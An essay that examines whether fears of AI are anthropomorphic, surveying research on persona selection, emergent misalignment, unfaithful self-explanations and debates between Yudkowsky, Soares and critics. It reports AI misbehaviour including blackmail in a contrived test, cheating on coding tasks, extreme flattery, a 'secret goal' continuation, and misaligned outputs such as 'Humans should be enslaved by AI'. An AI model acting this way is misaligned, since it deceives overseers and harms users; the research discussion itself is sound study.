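Yudkowsky and Soares believe that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, but they reject two popular stories of how this would happen. In one, AIs resent working without pay and take revenge. This is anthropomorphic, because it assumes without argument that a machine would have human feelings about fairness. In the other, an AI carries on with its task until humanity is dead, never realising that people wanted something else. They call this story mechanomorphic, because it treats a highly intelligent system like a runaway lawnmower. An AI that was good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

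In their view, *The Matrix* combines the errors. The film portrays its machines as cold and unfeeling, as machines are expected to be, and therefore as disgusted by human emotion, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2001, using folklore. A genie twists a wish because it resents taking orders, whereas a golem (a clay servant brought to life) digs a ditch ten miles long because it doesn't understand the instruction. He thought both stories led people to worry about the wording of commands when they should have been asking what the AI wants.

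### Is the fear of AI a projection too?

Critics say that the fear of AI is itself anthropomorphic. A contributor to the online magazine Edge quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Wanting to dominate others is a trait of certain animals, and intelligence doesn't require it. The contributor adds that people who have lost their old gods may be looking for new ones, which would explain why they speak of AI as either a saviour or Satan.

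The writer Venkatesh Rao makes a broader objection in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, as bridges and nuclear weapons do, but compares any special fear of it to a fear of ghosts. In his view, people take a vague trait they find in themselves, such as intelligence or intention, and imagine a "super" version of it in a machine. They justify this with something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a program can look. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable also "looks ahead" a thousand moves, but nobody thinks it is a superior mind.

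Rao argued that words like "intention" make sense only for a being with experiences of its own. He doubted that GPT-3 or DALL-E 2 could have such experiences, because internet data does not present a coherent world in the way that an infant's senses do. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) made a similar complaint about AI safety research, including a study by the AI company Anthropic. Costa argues that researchers project intentions and even feelings onto models, and that this affects how they design their tests as well as how they interpret the results.

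Pinker's objection holds against much science fiction, but Yudkowsky already agrees with it. He wrote in 2001 that rebellion comes naturally only to evolved creatures like us, and that an AI exterminating humanity would not make speeches about how humans had had their time. He and Soares expect an AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, or as a useful step towards it. The danger they describe doesn't depend on hatred or ambition.

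*Creating Friendly AI* shows how this could happen with the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI needs memory to model congestion, so it has a reason to acquire and keep memory without being greedy. If it cares only about traffic, it might also run over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It is rather like the golem, a limited system to which it has never occurred that running people over is bad. The more advanced AI in the 2025 book would know that people object and would do it anyway.

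Deep Blue is a fair answer to Rao's claim about experience. It tried to win, in the sense that matters to an opponent, and Kasparov lost whether or not Deep Blue experienced anything. Rao could reply that a chess program is an ordinary machine with ordinary risks. A reader of his essay pressed him on that by asking about AIs that could make plans, invent technology and recover from setbacks. Did he think that nobody would ever build them, that they would never want to harm us, or that they would be unable to? That seems the right question, and calling the fear a projection doesn't answer it.

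### What indifference assumes

The reply from indifference needs fewer human traits than the story of revenge, but it still makes assumptions about an AI's goals. A simple model makes them easier to see. Suppose that an AI scores each plan as G + wH, where G is progress towards its own goal, H is how well people fare, and w is the weight it gives to people. Hatred would be a negative w, and indifference is a w of zero. Now take two plans, with invented numbers:

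| Plan | G | H | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Use the land they live on | 101 | −1,000 | 101 | 91 |

If the AI gives people no weight (w = 0), it takes the land for a gain of 1%, even if it doesn't hate them. But a weight of only 0.01 would reverse the choice, so the argument works only if the AI cares almost nothing about people.

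The usual support for this is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Segyges, who rejects the book's conclusion, thinks the basic thesis is roughly correct but objects to what people infer from it. The thesis implies that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely. Yudkowsky's own advice about the space of minds is a reason not to assume that every powerful AI would be indifferent. He and Soares need evidence about how developers make AIs, and they say that the case has to rest on such details.

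The model also assumes that more resources always help. If the AI's goal were complete at 100, the AI would have no reason to take the land, because it would add nothing. Some goals seem to have no such limit. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI has to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment to do it. He was more hopeful at the time, and thought an AI that fully understood human judgements about friendliness might avoid this.

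The most basic assumption is that the AI has goals at all. Rao complains that people use "intention" for everything from a thermostat to an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips, as though the word obviously meant the same thing in each case. Another of his readers suggested that relentlessly pursuing a goal is itself a human trait, and that people project it onto AI but leave out empathy.

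Yudkowsky defines goals without referring to feelings. He imagines an adding machine that adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63, and 2 to 65. It seems to have the goal of reaching 67, because it does different things in different situations and always gets the same result. We can predict that it will add 3 to 64. A thermostat fits this definition in a small way, and so would an AI that kept finding new ways to reach the same result.

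But Yudkowsky describes how the prediction could fail. The machine may have no representation of 67, only a separate reflex for each number it has encountered. Given a new number such as 61, it might add 8 and get 69. An AI built from such reflexes could still be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, but we couldn't infer that it would seek more resources just because they would help it reach its apparent goal.

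## Does the warning hold for AI trained on human writing?

Xenophanes' horse would draw gods that look like horses, whatever the gods were actually like. But what people write does affect what a language model produces, because developers train it to predict text, mostly written by people, and then train it further to act as an assistant. So when a language model resembles a person, the resemblance may come from its training, and someone who notices it isn't necessarily projecting.

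Yudkowsky argued that a mind would have human traits only if something had put them there. Training on human writing could do that, though perhaps only for some traits. A model could resemble people in its behaviour, in the computation that produces the behaviour, or in its goals, and a resemblance in one doesn't guarantee a resemblance in the others. Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice looked human, but it came from a search that no human could carry out.

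### Characters learned from text

The persona selection model is a theory of why AI assistants behave so much like people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who wrote *The Persona Selection Model* for Anthropic, credit the general idea to several earlier writers. It has three steps:

1. In pre-training, a network learns to continue documents. Many documents are about people, so predicting them well requires some model of what people believe and want. Given a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, one network continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference.
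2. In post-training, developers show the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the answers they prefer. This refines one character out of the many that the network can already portray.
3. The traits of that character, or persona, largely determine how the assistant behaves.

Marks and colleagues therefore separate the Assistant from the network that produces it. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as a reader discusses David's, but they are more doubtful about attributing beliefs and goals to the network.

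Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks by Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Some of Claude's human manner is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but it is hard to see why anyone would train it to say that it would wear a blazer.

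In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a dangerous AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that post-training gave Claude this goal and think the model drew on stories about AI, in which case it was resembling a human idea of a machine.

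Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that a network may be unable to portray a competent Assistant accurately, just as a novelist who knows no better may have a character say that water boils at 50°C. This explanation is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and most strange behaviour counts as poor execution. A better test is to change one thing a model learns and see what else changes.

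### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that included a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about other things. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports one answer to a request for philosophical thoughts: "Humans should be enslaved by AI." Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

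The code contains nothing about enslaving anyone. Marks and colleagues suggest that a type of character connects the two, since "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". On this view, training makes it more likely that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give the answers in the examples.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into the code with probability 0.5, and an honest one would do so by accident with probability 0.005. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is:

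(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.00995 ≈ 0.50

Now suppose the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class. Honest and malicious assistants would both supply it, so the probability of malice would stay at 1%. Betley's team also trained models on the same flawed code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, and the broad misalignment did not appear on the standard questions. Some of it may only have been hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment can return when a question resembles the training examples. Training doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as Bayesian inference is somewhat too strong.

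Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, looked for the character inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code, since training on bad advice in any of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

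Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a method that splits the activity into about 2.1 million features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

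Two more studies extended this work. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and retrieved stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a small part of one model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the broad misalignment disappeared.

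These experiments are the best evidence that a model's likeness to people goes deeper than vocabulary. But a change of character explains only part of the results. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. So fine-tuning seems to make all the characters cruder, as well as making the Assistant darker.

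The type of training data also matters. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on answers by an "evil" character became strongly misaligned, as the theory predicts, but models trained on incorrect advice showed little misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that training on incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, so the effect probably depends on the model and the details of training.

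Some of the behaviour comes from other AIs. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigated why Google's Gemini model was confused about dates and, in a contrived test, resorted to blackmail. The main cause was the "teacher", an earlier model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They treat persona selection as one of seven possible explanations for why such traits are hard to filter out. As developers train models on more text written by other models, human writing explains the result less directly.

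### How a model adds two numbers

A model can give the same answer as a person without reaching it the same way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. In parallel, one route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, which together gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

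The mismatch arises because human writing contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, and a model trained to predict that writing will produce one when asked. It would probably do so whether or not it had carried the 1. Its explanation is therefore weak evidence about its method, for the same reason that the horse's drawing was no evidence about the gods.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, supports a similar caution about written working. In one calculation, Claude started with the final number and then wrote steps that led to it, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the steps came first.

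In other parts of the study, the researchers found processes more like our own. They gave the model a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what to check next. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. The prompt never named the condition, but features for it were active inside the network. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. Its original answer therefore depended partly on the diagnosis, as a doctor's would. The researchers could conclude this because they had intervened in the network, but they warn that this was a single brief case.

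A model's statements about its own character are also unreliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better. They also asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

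| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the last three rows always identified with the aligned AI. Even the accurate self-descriptions in the first row might not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model portraying a malicious assistant could call itself malicious just because that character would say so.

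### Human drives or alien drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. The closest thing to evidence they found was a list in its online appendix of six kinds of bad behaviour by AIs, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues answer that all the cases are recognisably human, including the Grok episode, since Hitler was a person.

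Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay begins by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They and Anthropic's researchers have an obvious interest in the answer. That interest is a good reason to check their evidence, but rejecting their conclusion because of it would be the genetic fallacy.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers trained it on human text and then repeatedly trained it to sound helpful. Many different goals could lead a system to play a friendly role during training, and most of them might turn out badly once it had more power.

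Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would make us suspect anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but it would be silly to believe so without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the coworker partly from having known many people, few of whom were poisoners. The two sides dispute whether that experience carries over to AI.

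Their better argument is that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations unlike the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. In a point-by-point reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, S.K. says that no existing model would gain anything by trying, because none could take over or survive without people. That is a fair point about takeover, but it also makes the theory harder to test before it is too late. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Barnett and colleagues that predictions about future AI need a theory supported by evidence. A commenter discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the same forum answers that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them in advance.

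The sides also disagree about how much control training gives developers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate well but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Another commenter in the forum discussion objects that developers adjust the connections through a simple measure of error and a simple update rule, both of which could easily fit into DNA. Developers can change every connection without knowing which changes would produce a particular motive.

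The insecure-code experiments provide some evidence for both sides. Betley's team trained a model to write code with security flaws, and the model then talked like a would-be tyrant. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers don't simply get what they train for. But the would-be tyrant is a familiar human type, which is what Barnett and colleagues would expect.

S.K. offers a better candidate for an alien drive. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which urged users to post messages about it online, and S.K. says people still struggle to explain this. Someone who thinks AI drives are human could answer that mystical writing is human too. The two theories are hard to tell apart unless their supporters say beforehand which behaviours would count as alien.

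S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since ordinary human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. A forum commenter similarly calls alien preferences a "red herring", because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous. This seems right about safety. Human-like motives make an AI easier to predict, but people still have to find out which human it is like.

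The persona selection model makes the vengeful AI that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected plausible again. Marks and colleagues warn that if the Assistant seems to have been mistreated, the network may portray it as resentful, and it may then sabotage its developer. Training on human stories provides a reason for vengeful behavior that the older idea lacked, and this reason applies whether or not the system feels anything.

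All this assumes that the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. Marks and colleagues contrast two views of the network. In the first, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. In the second, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to set a probability problem if a coin landed heads, and to ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the network before post-training usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. So the Assistant's preferences were affecting text that the Assistant was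 not supposed to be writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the character's traits may affect everything the network produces. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which view is correct.

Marks and colleagues also give a reason why the likeness to humans might fade. A network that starts from random settings can learn superhuman chess or Go without seeing any human games, so its goals cannot come from human characters. Assistants may become less humanlike too as developers add more trial-and-error training after the network has learned from text. Developers expanded such training substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona selection model had become a worse guide to how assistants behave.
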